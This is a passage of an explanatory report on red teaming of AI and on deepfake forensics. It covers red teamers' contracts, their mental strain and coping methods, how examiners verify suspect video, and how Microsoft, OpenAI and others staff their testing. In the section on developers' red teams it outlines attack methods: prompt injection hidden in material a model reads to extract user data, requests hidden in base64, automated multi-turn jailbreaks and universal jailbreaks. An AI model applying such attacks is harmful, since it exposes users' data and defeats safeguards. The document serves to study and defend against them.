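### Employees, contractors and vendors

Gillespie and colleagues argue that a red teamer's contract affects what they can refuse and what they can say. Permanent employees have the most security, but they may be unable to turn down a red teaming request, and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies may also rely on minority employees to provide a viewpoint that the rest of the team lacks. Volunteers can broaden the range of views, but someone has to organise them, negotiate access to the models and persuade the developer to act on the results.

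Gillespie and colleagues also see companies shifting the work to outside vendors, often overseas, as social media companies did with content moderation (reviewing users' posts for harmful material). When a company splits a task among contractors in several countries, it is harder to establish who is responsible for their working conditions. Contractors also have fewer legal protections and little prospect of promotion. The paper is an essay rather than a study, so it gives no figures for the size of this shift. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, though they say they used no internal Microsoft information.

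The Chinese interviews partly support the argument. The e-commerce engineer said companies had handed the labelling of harmful content to a "massive, third-party team" because there was too much for their own staff to handle. A tester at an outside firm said his company recruits especially aggressive users and places them among its professional red teamers.

A contracted workforce can be far larger than any team in the table. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a project for Meta had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI would handle conversations about suicide, drugs and sex. Although the contractors were testing competitors' products, their work fits the broad definition of red teaming because they imitated vulnerable users to see whether the chatbots would respond badly.

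Most other recent reporting is about contractors who train AI models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. After losing her marketing work to AI, she took a contract with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample questions, ideal answers and marking criteria, and managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed.

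Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people who take such contracts as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, lists problems American data workers face, including low wages, unpaid training, sudden loss of access to work and a lack of mental health protection.

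A cancelled project could also leave contract red teamers without income, because companies such as Claru hire them by the session without promising a number of hours. However, none of these accounts shows that red teamers live the same way. Red teamers are also more likely to see disturbing material than people who mark a chatbot's grammar, which makes the lack of sick pay or health insurance more serious.

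### The strain of the work

Most companies in the Chinese study offered red teamers no formal psychological support. One tester said his employer gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Another compared hours of labelling harmful output to sitting through a psychological experiment.

The e-commerce engineer said her team had come to divide the checking of AI-made pornography by sex. Men originally did most of it, but some found that it affected their private lives and moved to other tasks or resigned. Managers thought women were less likely to leave and gradually gave all of this work to them. The account is mostly hers, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it is evidence about only one team.

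In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Only nine of those surveyed were red teamers, and four of them also did both of the other jobs, so the figures for red teamers are rough. They spent a median of 15 hours a week on potentially harmful content, in stretches of about an hour and a half a day. Across the whole sample, most people spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and those with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse.

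Red teamers had fewer hours of exposure but described a distinct strain that Zhang and colleagues call moral injury, which is distress at having done something that violates one's own values. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn the language, then used it at work. Red teamers who were better at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about having done so.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains why playing an abuser may be harder on people than viewing abuse. A moderator sees material that someone else made, while a red teamer has to think as an abuser would, help create the material and then record how it was done. This makes it easier for red teamers to feel guilt or shame and to wonder what kind of person is able to do this. Similarly, studies of American veterans found that those who had killed someone in war had more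 symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who hadn't, even after accounting for their exposure to violence.

Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teaming may distress people even though they know they are harming nobody. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she answered questions wrongly. The participants knew she wasn't real, yet they showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The experiment makes lasting harm to red teamers plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because stress during a laboratory session may pass quickly.

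In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and others look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice, and rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after. The average rise in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Negative feelings rose by a similar margin, and participants came to believe that others saw their group less favourably. Their self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change measurably.

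The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants, who had reacted with a pounding heart or a sense of shame. But 14 said the session was too short and they would have liked to continue. Many also felt they were protecting people like themselves. Red teamers can evidently find the work both upsetting and worthwhile, so their willingness to continue doesn't mean they are unharmed.

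The participants were attacking their own group's reputation, which probably made the session more painful than, for example, testing whether a model would help with hacking. On the other hand, the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and an employer might not screen anyone. The experiment had no comparison group that only read the same replies, so it can't separate the effect of provoking prejudice from that of seeing it. It also didn't follow professionals over months of work. Some red teamers report no distress, and Pendse and colleagues note that the crowd workers Anthropic recruited felt positive about their tasks.

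### Safeguards, borrowed and tested

Pendse and colleagues looked to four other professions that involve similar strain for ways to protect red teamers. They borrow from actors the practice of stepping out of role after a performance, in which actors do something to reassert who they are and then talk about how the part felt. A red teamer could keep a separate user account for playing malicious characters, log out of it at the end of a session, and discuss the experience with colleagues.

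Trauma therapists cope better with constant exposure to suffering when they see their work as part of a larger effort. A company could encourage the same sense of shared purpose by telling red teamers which safety features came from their findings, though this would be difficult at a company that had ordered its testers to stop. Red teamers could also adopt war photographers' habits of monitoring their exposure to disturbing images, as they would with radiation, and learning their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Content moderators have found that small pictures and silent video are easier to bear.

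These methods come from other jobs, and Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of any of them on red teamers. The closest evidence is a study of content moderators. Moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employers made mental health services available, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. These results don't prove that counselling fails or that talking to colleagues works, because distressed people may be more likely to seek counselling and less likely to talk to colleagues.

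Kim and colleagues gave their participants a five-minute breathing exercise, a rest and a debriefing, but they can't say whether any of it helped because they took their second set of measurements before the break. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate how useful they found various tools and coping strategies, and later discussed their recommendations with 14 content workers in workshops. Disconnecting from work got the highest average rating among coping strategies, 4.1 out of 5. Such ratings can help an employer choose what to offer, but they measure what workers like rather than what reduces harm. One red teamer was relieved to work from a list of prepared prompts because "I didn't come up with this". That idea at least comes from red teaming itself, and a company could test it easily by comparing people who write their own prompts with people given prepared ones.

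Everyone in the 2023 survey had access to professional help such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Gillespie and colleagues warn organisers not to assume that nobody needed a counsellor just because nobody used one, since workers may fear for their jobs or be ashamed to ask. Content moderators have said they worried that a counsellor would report back to their employer.

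Pendse and colleagues therefore want employers to change the contracts as well. Many red teamers work from project to project and get no health insurance through the job. A professional body like the American actors' union could negotiate insurance for them, along with paid time to recover after a session. It could also bring together people who work alone. Non-disclosure agreements typically cover the weaknesses that red teamers find but may not cover how the work feels, so red teamers from rival companies might be free to discuss that.

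## How people who check suspect media do their work

People who check suspect media work on files that strangers made and that others have usually copied, cropped or compressed since, whereas red teamers write much of the harmful material they study. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what’s real* goes through an examination step by step, using an invented case set in 2030. A woman brings an examiner a memory stick with a surveillance video in which her son appears to shoot a man in an alley. Most of the methods it describes exist today, and examiners in real cases have run into trouble at several of the steps.

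### One video from start to finish

Before watching the video, the examiner connects the memory stick to an offline computer through a write blocker, a device that stops the computer from changing anything on the stick. Then they calculate the file's hash, a string of characters computed from its contents. Altering a single pixel would produce a completely different string. The hash matches the one on the prosecution's affidavit, so the examiner has the same file the prosecution plans to use. They copy it, check that the copy has the same hash, lock the original away and work on the copy. This step requires training in handling evidence but no knowledge of AI. A matching hash can reassure people more than it should, because it shows only that nobody has altered the file since the police hashed it. A deepfake that the police had downloaded would pass the same test.

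The examiner next checks the metadata, which covers dates, device and software. All the time stamps read midnight, the device field is blank, and the software tag belongs to a video encoder that social platforms commonly use. An examiner who didn't know what platforms do to files might take these gaps for signs of forgery. In *TRIED*, a paper from the human rights organisation WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak write that platforms may rewrite a file's metadata and lower its quality during upload. The gaps therefore show only that the video didn't come straight from a security camera.

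The examiner also looks for Content Credentials, signed provenance records that some cameras and programs attach. Platforms often strip these too. When Washington Post journalists attached credentials to an AI-made video in 2025, every major platform they tried removed them.

Tracing earlier copies takes the skills of an investigative reporter. The examiner finds a version posted two hours before the police downloaded theirs, and its partial credentials show that it was made with a phone. A faint, rhythmic flicker at the edge of a wall then shows that somebody filmed a screen. The flicker appears when a phone camera, which records each frame line by line, is out of step with the screen's refresh rate.

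*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran that somebody had recorded from a monitor playing security footage. An analyst could wrongly take this as a sign that the clip was fake. The security system overwrote its footage every 72 hours, so someone may have filmed the monitor to save real evidence. An analyst who relied on a recording's credentials could make the opposite mistake and accept a fake, because a phone that films a fake on a screen still signs the recording as its own.

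Finding the original footage can provide much of the evidence that a video was altered. In January 2026 fact-checkers at the Indian organisation CyberPeace examined a video in which a politician from Jammu and Kashmir appeared to call the prime minister an agent of Pakistan's intelligence service. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi* (2026) describes how they traced the footage to a genuine media interaction, then ran a detector on the extracted sound. The detector rated the voice as partly AI-generated. The two findings support each other, since real footage with a different soundtrack would be suspicious whatever the detector's score.

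In the alley case, the examiner has no original and so relies more on the detector, which flags the area around the shooter's face. The examiner also searches for a watermark, an invisible pattern that some AI companies build into their output, but finds only uncertain traces, perhaps because filming a screen damages watermarks.

To interpret a detector's result, an examiner has to know what the detector was built to find. The company IntelCenter warns in its article *Deepfakes* that a "synthetic" result may mean only that somebody enlarged a real picture with AI. Many detectors concentrate on faces and can miss generated smoke or vehicles. The 2026 evaluation in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* found that detectors performed close to chance on generated videos. Harmless editing can also trigger a false positive. Wojciak and anlen describe a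 video from a legal case against protesters in Georgia that a tool flagged as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle.

After running the detector, the examiner looks at the frames by eye, which takes experience of how cameras and compression behave. In this video, the jacket, hands and wall have the coarse grain of a security camera in harsh light, but the face is smoother. The outline of the jaw also jitters slightly, as though two layers were misaligned. Some cameras smooth skin automatically, so a smooth face alone would be weak evidence, but this camera didn't smooth the hands. Checking the shadows wouldn't help much here, because a forger who replaces only the face leaves the real body's shadow in place.

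Sound is often the hardest part of a case to analyze, because background noise and people talking over each other can hide the signs of AI. Examiners may compare a voice with authentic recordings of the same person. Wojciak and anlen report that in one case from Bolivia, a team also made its own AI clone of a businessman's voice and compared it with the suspect recording. In another, a native Spanish-speaking linguist used rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a recording of former president Evo Morales was authentic. An examiner who doesn't know the language can't make that check and has to rely on the software. Even a perfect detector wouldn't flag a human impersonator, because no AI is involved.

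The examiner compares the video with later footage from the same camera. The brickwork matches, so AI didn't invent the whole scene. The shooter holds the gun in his left hand, but the son is right-handed. Mirroring can't explain this, because it would have reversed the brickwork too.

Finally, the examiner visits the alley, measures the camera's height (12 feet) and downward angle, and uses trigonometry to calculate that the shooter is three inches taller than the son. This estimate is less exact than it sounds. Suppose the shooter's feet appear 30 degrees below the horizontal. His horizontal distance from the camera is then 12 feet divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 20.8 feet. If he is six feet tall, the top of his head appears about 16 degrees below the horizontal. An error of one degree in that angle would change the estimated height by nearly five inches. Posture and shoes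 add more uncertainty, so a real report would need to give a margin of error.

The examiner concludes that someone put the son's face on the real shooter, then filmed the result from a screen to remove the watermark. The examiner can be more confident that the face was altered, because the grain, the jitter and the detector all point to it. The reason for filming the screen is a guess, and nothing in the file identifies the forger or the real shooter.

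### What journalists and intelligence analysts want from a detector

Few people who check media have time for all of this. Matthew Wright, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and his colleagues studied what 30 US intelligence analysts, 24 US journalists and 11 Bangladeshi journalists need from detection software. *Towards an All-in-One Media Forensics Tool* (2026), the University of Zurich's announcement of a talk by Wright, gives their main conclusion, which is that all three groups need one tool for video, sound and pictures, with an interface that helps people find the right analysis.

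For the American journalists, the researchers invented a role-playing game based on Dungeons & Dragons. Each player received a breaking news story with a video of unknown origin. They could check the video using ordinary reporting methods or DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists, and then had to decide whether to publish. The first reporter to try the game over Zoom describes the story as a potential "bombshell" in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. The game let the researchers see when journalists turned to the detector and whether its result changed their decision, which a questionnaire couldn't have captured as well.

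The journalists usually contacted sources they already trusted first. They tended to use the detector after they hit an obstacle, such as lack of time, and they checked more thoroughly when a video could have serious social or political effects. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) reports that a few relied too heavily on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression. The researchers also ran the role-play in Bangladesh, and across the two countries they saw confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs) and automation bias (trusting a machine too readily).

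The two biases are worse together than either is alone. If a journalist who thinks a video is fake stops checking when the detector agrees and looks further when it disagrees, the detector will make them more confident whether they are right or wrong. This is more likely when they have no time to call sources, because they then have no other evidence to weigh against the detector's score.

The game involved only 24 Americans, whose reputations were not at stake, so it can't establish how often working journalists over-trust detectors. Wright's colleagues also develop DeFake, so they have a reason to find that journalists need such a tool. But they advised against releasing detectors until journalists better understand the tools' limits, which did not serve their own interest.

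Users in several fields want a detector to give reasons as well as a score. For *Designing Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025), Bezzaoui, Jarvers and colleagues interviewed experts from different sectors and found that they shared a worry about software that gives a verdict without showing how it was reached. Intelligence analysts encounter synthetic media in their daily work, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), and write assessments for senior decision-makers. Those readers may ask what a conclusion is based on, so analysts have a practical reason to want more than a score.

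Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that confidence scores were hard to interpret. A score of 80% may be only the software's internal rating, not an 80% chance that the file is fake, and the real chance also depends on what share of the files being checked are fake. Saniat Sohrawardi, one of DeFake's developers, wants detectors to come with a description of the conditions in which they work best and worst, since poor lighting or heavy compression can make the result unreliable.

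*ProtoExplorer* (2023) describes an interface for a detector that compares parts of a video with prototypes, which are typical patterns it has learned. A forensic expert can inspect the prototypes and delete or replace poor ones. In test sessions of 90 to 110 minutes, forensic experts thought aloud while examining a disputed video without knowing whether it was genuine. A newsroom on deadline would struggle to find that much time, even if its staff had the expertise.

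Explanations don't necessarily stop users from trusting a tool too much, because a convincing reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive. An all-in-one tool that shows four results side by side has a similar risk. A user may treat the results as independent evidence, although a badly compressed file could cause the same error in all four.

Some users make the opposite mistake and dismiss detectors too quickly. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they stop using a tool if it doesn't seem useful and don't try it again, so they may miss an update that fixes the problem.

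### How often forensic staff meet a deepfake

Áine MacDermott, who teaches digital forensics at Liverpool John Moores University, surveyed 59 people in forensics and security and presented the results at DFRWS EU 2026, a digital forensics conference. Her paper, *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, reports that only a minority had encountered deepfake evidence directly. When she asked more broadly about deepfakes or other manipulated media at work, she found "varied but substantial" exposure.

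MacDermott also asked how many cases requiring deepfake analysis each person had worked on. Of the 28 who gave a number, 21 said none. The other seven had worked on 24 cases between them, and one person accounted for ten of those. Another 14 people answered in words, such as "minimal exposure" or "not relevant to role".

These numbers don't show a typical police caseload. Only 13 respondents worked in law enforcement or government, while 17 were lecturers and four worked in forensic consultancy. Forty-six were in the United Kingdom. The survey does suggest that experience with deepfakes is limited and unevenly spread, so an examiner working on a first deepfake case may have no colleague nearby who has handled one.

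People who check suspect media may also lack written instructions. About 86% of respondents said that their employer had no guidance or legislation on deepfakes, or that they didn't know of any. That figure combines employers that need to write guidance with those that only need to tell staff about the guidance they have. MacDermott found that many practitioners work by trial and error, so two examiners could treat the same file differently. She recommends standard procedures for police digital forensics units, and training in how to make deepfakes as well as detect them.

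Some respondents also doubted the software. Fourteen considered current tools ineffective, nine thought they worked reasonably well, and 13 gave an answer in between. Nine had never used one or weren't sure. These are opinions, many from people who had handled few or no cases, so they are better evidence of what staff would trust than of how well the tools perform.

### Sharing a few experts among many

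Most organisations see too few difficult deepfakes to justify employing their own specialist. WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers with outside experts in media forensics. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* gives three reasons for setting it up: people on the front line couldn't reach forensic experts, the available detectors were unreliable, and the results were hard to interpret.

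WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives percentages for the Force's first two years, starting in March 2023, but not the number of cases or experts they are based on.

| Feature of the Force's cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Audio recordings | 64% |
| Videos | 31% |
| Images | 5% |
| Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results | 36% |
| Experts used other methods as well, such as metadata or tracking related accounts | 33% |

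The 36% failure rate may partly reflect how hard the cases are. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult" cases, and local fact-checkers have presumably dealt with the easier ones already. This may also explain why there is so much audio. A fact-checker can often find the source of a picture with a reverse image search, but no similar search exists for a leaked phone call, so detection software is the main option.

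Some experts declined cases in which the file's quality was too poor to give a reliable result, including a video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. Others chose not to watch an extremely graphic video and relied on software alone. Several tools agreed, but nobody could have caught an error like the one in Georgia.

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit reviews suspicious audio and video that anyone can send to its WhatsApp number. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a coalition, launched the unit in March 2024, just before a national election. By August it had reviewed "hundreds" of different files, according to its head, Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*. Most were videos, whereas most of the Force's cases were audio.

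An automated assistant receives each file, and the unit's staff review it. If they suspect AI was used, they run several detectors. If at least three detectors indicate AI, they send the file to outside forensic experts, then publish a report and send it to the person who asked. The unit also shares its analysis with 12 fact-checking media organisations. It has referred some cases to ElevenLabs, a voice-generation software company, which then banned users who had misused the software.

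The rule of three saves the experts time but lets some fakes through. Suppose the unit used five detectors that made their mistakes independently, and that each caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine files. Requiring at least three flags would send the experts less than 1% of genuine files, but only 68% of fakes. Real detectors often fail on the same compressed or noisy files, so their mistakes aren't independent and the rule is probably less reliable than this. *What is the DAU* (2026), by Tattle, an organisation that prepared the unit's records for public release, notes that detectors could contradict one another. Files on which they disagree may be the kind that need an expert.

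Analysts sometimes can't get the file they need to check. Researchers at DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, studied cases of suspected AI content from Brazil's 2024 local elections. They couldn't obtain the material in 20% of those cases, according to DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024), so having more experts wouldn't have helped with them.

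A shared unit can also lack local knowledge. The Force's experts told WITNESS several times that not knowing the language or context had limited their analysis. In September 2026 WITNESS started the first regional version of the Force, in Brazil, with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts. WITNESS's *Reality Check* links the launch to the October elections. A Brazilian fact-checking group had already found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates.

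The Indian fact-checking group BOOM published 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, and 219 of them, or about four a week, concerned AI-generated content, according to Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*. The AI share had risen to 20.5% from 8.35%. These figures understate the work because they exclude files that BOOM examined without publishing anything.

Staff numbers are much harder to find. In the early years of deepfakes, the news agency Reuters expanded the team that verified video from six people to 12 over two years, according to Digiday's *Reuters created a deepfake video to train its journalists against fake news*. The team checked every kind of suspect video. Hazel Baker, who led the work, said at the time that there was "not a slew of deepfakes" on her desk and that Reuters was preparing for them.

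Private firms also share experts among clients, as Nisos did in the voicemail case, but most of what they publish about their response teams is marketing. MediaNews4U describes an Indian service called NaMoKavach that promises a confidential assessment within two working days. The description comes from a detection company's report, so it shows what the service offers but not how quickly it delivers. Two days might be soon enough for someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement, but it would be too slow for an accounts department that has to judge a call while it is happening.

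### How much proof is enough

A bank employee deciding whether to release a payment needs to know whether the customer really gave the instruction, not whether AI made the caller's voice. They can find out by ringing a number the bank already holds for the customer. A false alarm causes a short delay, so the employee can act on slight suspicion. A detector with many false positives could still be useful here if the checks are quick and staff don't start ignoring its alerts.

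Banks may never learn whether a fraud involved synthetic media. In a Forrester Consulting survey for Experian, 58% of fraud experts said they struggled to tell. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 senior decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Experian sells fraud prevention, so it benefits if the problem looks hard. But if the 58% figure is even roughly right, companies' own counts of deepfake fraud are unreliable, and so are any staffing plans based on them.

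An editor needs stronger evidence than a bank, because a published mistake spreads and is hard to take back. Editors can also wait or leave the video out. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes newsroom checks that examine both a file's technical features and its history, including who posted it first and whether accounts spread it in a coordinated way. Sohrawardi argues that journalists could verify any information from context without a detector, though it would take longer. This claim is too optimistic for cases such as a leaked phone call when the only witnesses deny that it took place.

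Rejecting real footage is a mistake too. After a glacial collapse caused deadly floods in Nepal in August 2026, fact-checkers found AI-made videos, old footage of other disasters, and authentic videos that people had wrongly suspected were AI-made. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that it was real but had difficulty presenting evidence of this. One clear trace of manipulation can prove that somebody altered a file, but finding no trace doesn't prove that the file is authentic, because the examiner may have missed one. Proving authenticity usually takes other evidence, such as a second recording of the event or accounts from people who were there.

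Journalists may also need a detailed analysis of an obvious fake so they can explain it to readers. Fact-checkers asked the Force to analyze a plainly fake video of Burkina Faso's leader because they wanted to teach their audience how such videos work.

In court, an examiner has to defend the method as well as the conclusion. The other side can ask who had the file, what the software does and how often it is wrong. This is why the imagined examiner hashes the video before watching it. MacDermott describes a "deepfake defence", in which a party claims that real evidence is fake, so examiners may have to defend ordinary recordings that nobody would have questioned in the past. She also notes that checking a suspected deepfake takes longer than checking other media.

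The findings need to show different things depending on who relies on them. In the alley case, the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and strong signs of an altered face might be enough. A prosecutor who wanted to use the same video would need good evidence that it was authentic. The examiner should reach the same conclusion for either client.

That is difficult for someone who has just met the accused man's mother. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) also warns of "impostor bias", a tendency to suspect that genuine media is AI-made because one knows how good AI has become. It recommends training examiners about bias and keeping irrelevant information from them. But journalists rely most on context, which in the alley case included the details about the shooter's left hand and the 72-hour overwriting. A laboratory could do both by having one examiner analyse the file without knowing who requested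 the analysis or what result they hope for, and a second examiner consider the surrounding facts afterwards.

Software companies produce some of the interviews in which expert witnesses describe this work. Forensic Focus' *The Impact Of AI And Deepfakes On Digital Evidence Authentication* (2026) features Georg Jeitler, an Austrian forensic expert, and is billed as including his views on the role of Amped Authenticate in detecting manipulation. The site lists the program's maker, Amped Software, as the article's author. Peraton's job advertisement is better evidence that examiners use the program, because Peraton gains nothing by promoting it, though an employer's preference doesn't show how accurate the program is.

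## How organisations describe their own red teams

AI developers use four kinds of red teamer: permanent staff, invited outside experts, contract or crowd testers, and bounty hunters, who are paid only for valid findings. OpenAI has used all four. The four groups differ in who chooses what to attack, how early the testers see the model, how they are paid, and who can insist on a fix. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own research papers and system cards (documents describing how a developer tested a new model).

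### Microsoft's permanent team

Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's security red teams in 2018. At first it looked for ordinary security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or about one operation every two and a half weeks.

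To decide what to test, the team identifies the harm a product could do, then works out how somebody might cause it. A model deserves more attention when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write stories. The team also skips attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. Larger models can often decode base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so an attacker may be able to hide a forbidden request in it. Testing this on a small model that can't decode base64 would waste time.

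Many operations target a whole product, including the databases and filters around the model. In one, testers found an attack that they would have missed by testing the model alone. They used prompts in a less common language to discover the product's internal functions, then hid instructions in material that the model would read. The instructions made the model write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data.

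The number of products grew too large for people to test entirely by hand, so the team built a program called PyRIT. It writes variations on a prompt, disguises them with encodings, runs attacks over several messages and scores the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times, which helps because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scoring worked well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but was less reliable in medicine, hacking and weapons. The team asked a subject specialist when neither its members nor the software could judge a reply. Models have improved a lot since then, so software can probably do more of the scoring now.

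People on the team still decide which risks matter and define new kinds of harm. They have posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and they are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for such tests.

Microsoft's red team finds problems but doesn't fix them. The testers found that an outdated component in a video-processing product would let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Microsoft's paper doesn't describe the red team as having the power to stop a release, so if a product team refused to fix a flaw, the testers would presumably have to persuade someone more senior.

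### How large the in-house teams are

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give the size of Microsoft's red team. Their paper has 26 authors, but some may work elsewhere in Microsoft, and some team members may not have helped to write it. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing the model, using more than 70 of the company's security and safety experts as well as PyRIT, which ran almost a million conversations. The 70 may include people on loan from other departments.

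Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had grown to 11 people by December 2024, Schechner reported in *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic was much smaller then, so the figure is not a reliable guide to the team's present size, though a more recent advertisement reposted from Anthropic still calls it "small". The team belongs to the company's policy organisation, according to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, and its focus in 2026 is on highly autonomous and self-improving AI. Much of this work is research into what AI could do, whereas Microsoft's team tests one product after another, so comparing their headcounts would give little indication of which company tests its products more thoroughly.

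A bioweapons test once delayed the release of one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, though this doesn't mean the red team itself can order a delay. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's in-house testers can see more than outside attackers can. When testing GPT-6 Astra, they could read the model's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This helped them understand why an attack had failed and adjust it. The card doesn't give the number of people who did this work.

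### Experts from outside OpenAI

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own staff choose the first areas to test, because they know how they developed the model and have seen its early scores. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the search. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted testers who knew about natural science, hacking and the ways a model might act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also cite other companies that have published their practices, including Google, which described its AI red team as "ethical hackers" in 2023.

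Organisations face a trade-off in deciding when to bring in experts. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what the model might do in the wrong hands, but that version is harder to use, and later changes may make the findings obsolete. Testing a released product shows how it behaves for users, but they are already exposed to any problems the testers find. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases in 2024. Ten red teamers worked on versions still in development, and the final phase used the full iPhone app, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card. Testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied, so OpenAI built safeguards to keep it to its preset voices.

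METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, spent three weeks testing GPT-5 before its release. It looked for risks that can arise while a model is still inside the company, such as theft of the model or sabotage of AI research. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns for GPT-5 involved more than 400 testers and experts, who worked over 5,000 hours in total. They averaged about 12 or 13 hours each, and the total is about two and a half years of work for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

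In one OpenAI campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tested whether GPT-5 would help plan violent attacks. Each message went to both GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and the testers didn't know which model had written which reply. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. The testers had to give ratings throughout each conversation because OpenAI wanted to compare the models as well as find new failures.

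OpenAI also contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks. About half had tested its earlier models extensively, and the others knew computational biology. Over ten days they worked about 380 hours in total, or 20 hours each, and discussed their discoveries in a shared chat channel. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours worked. OpenAI judged that only three of these, or one for about every 127 hours, contained specific information of practical use for making a bioweapon, and that its filter would have blocked all three. The system card doesn't include the testers' pay.

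OpenAI decides what to do about the failures that outside experts report. After a campaign, its staff check whether each reply broke an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable. They want outsiders to set risk thresholds and rules that hold developers accountable for what testers find, but don't say who should enforce them.

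### Specialist firms and crowds

Gray Swan supplies developers with professional testers and crowdsourced testing. It has about 50 staff, according to its *Red Team Engineer* job advertisement. Its red team engineers work for private clients and also run the Arena, an online competition in which people attack AI models for cash prizes. They design the challenges, confirm that reported failures are real, and help catch cheats and distribute the prizes.

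OpenAI had competitors in the Arena try to get GPT-5 to help with bioweapons. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1%. The reports used only six distinct techniques, so a crowd can make many attempts that reveal few different weaknesses, and someone has to sort through the duplicates. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each technique and concluded that its filter would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading mistakes.

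Developers also buy testing time from firms. FAR.AI, another testing organisation, spent 80 hours testing GPT-5 over one week, the equivalent of two people working full time. It found one possible way past all the safeguards, but the attack made the model's answers much worse.

Four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026 and continued for over a month. According to OpenAI's system card, they concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI set the criteria for success and gave the testers more information than a real attacker would have, including the reasoning of the AI that checks replies for danger and the filters' classification of each message. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

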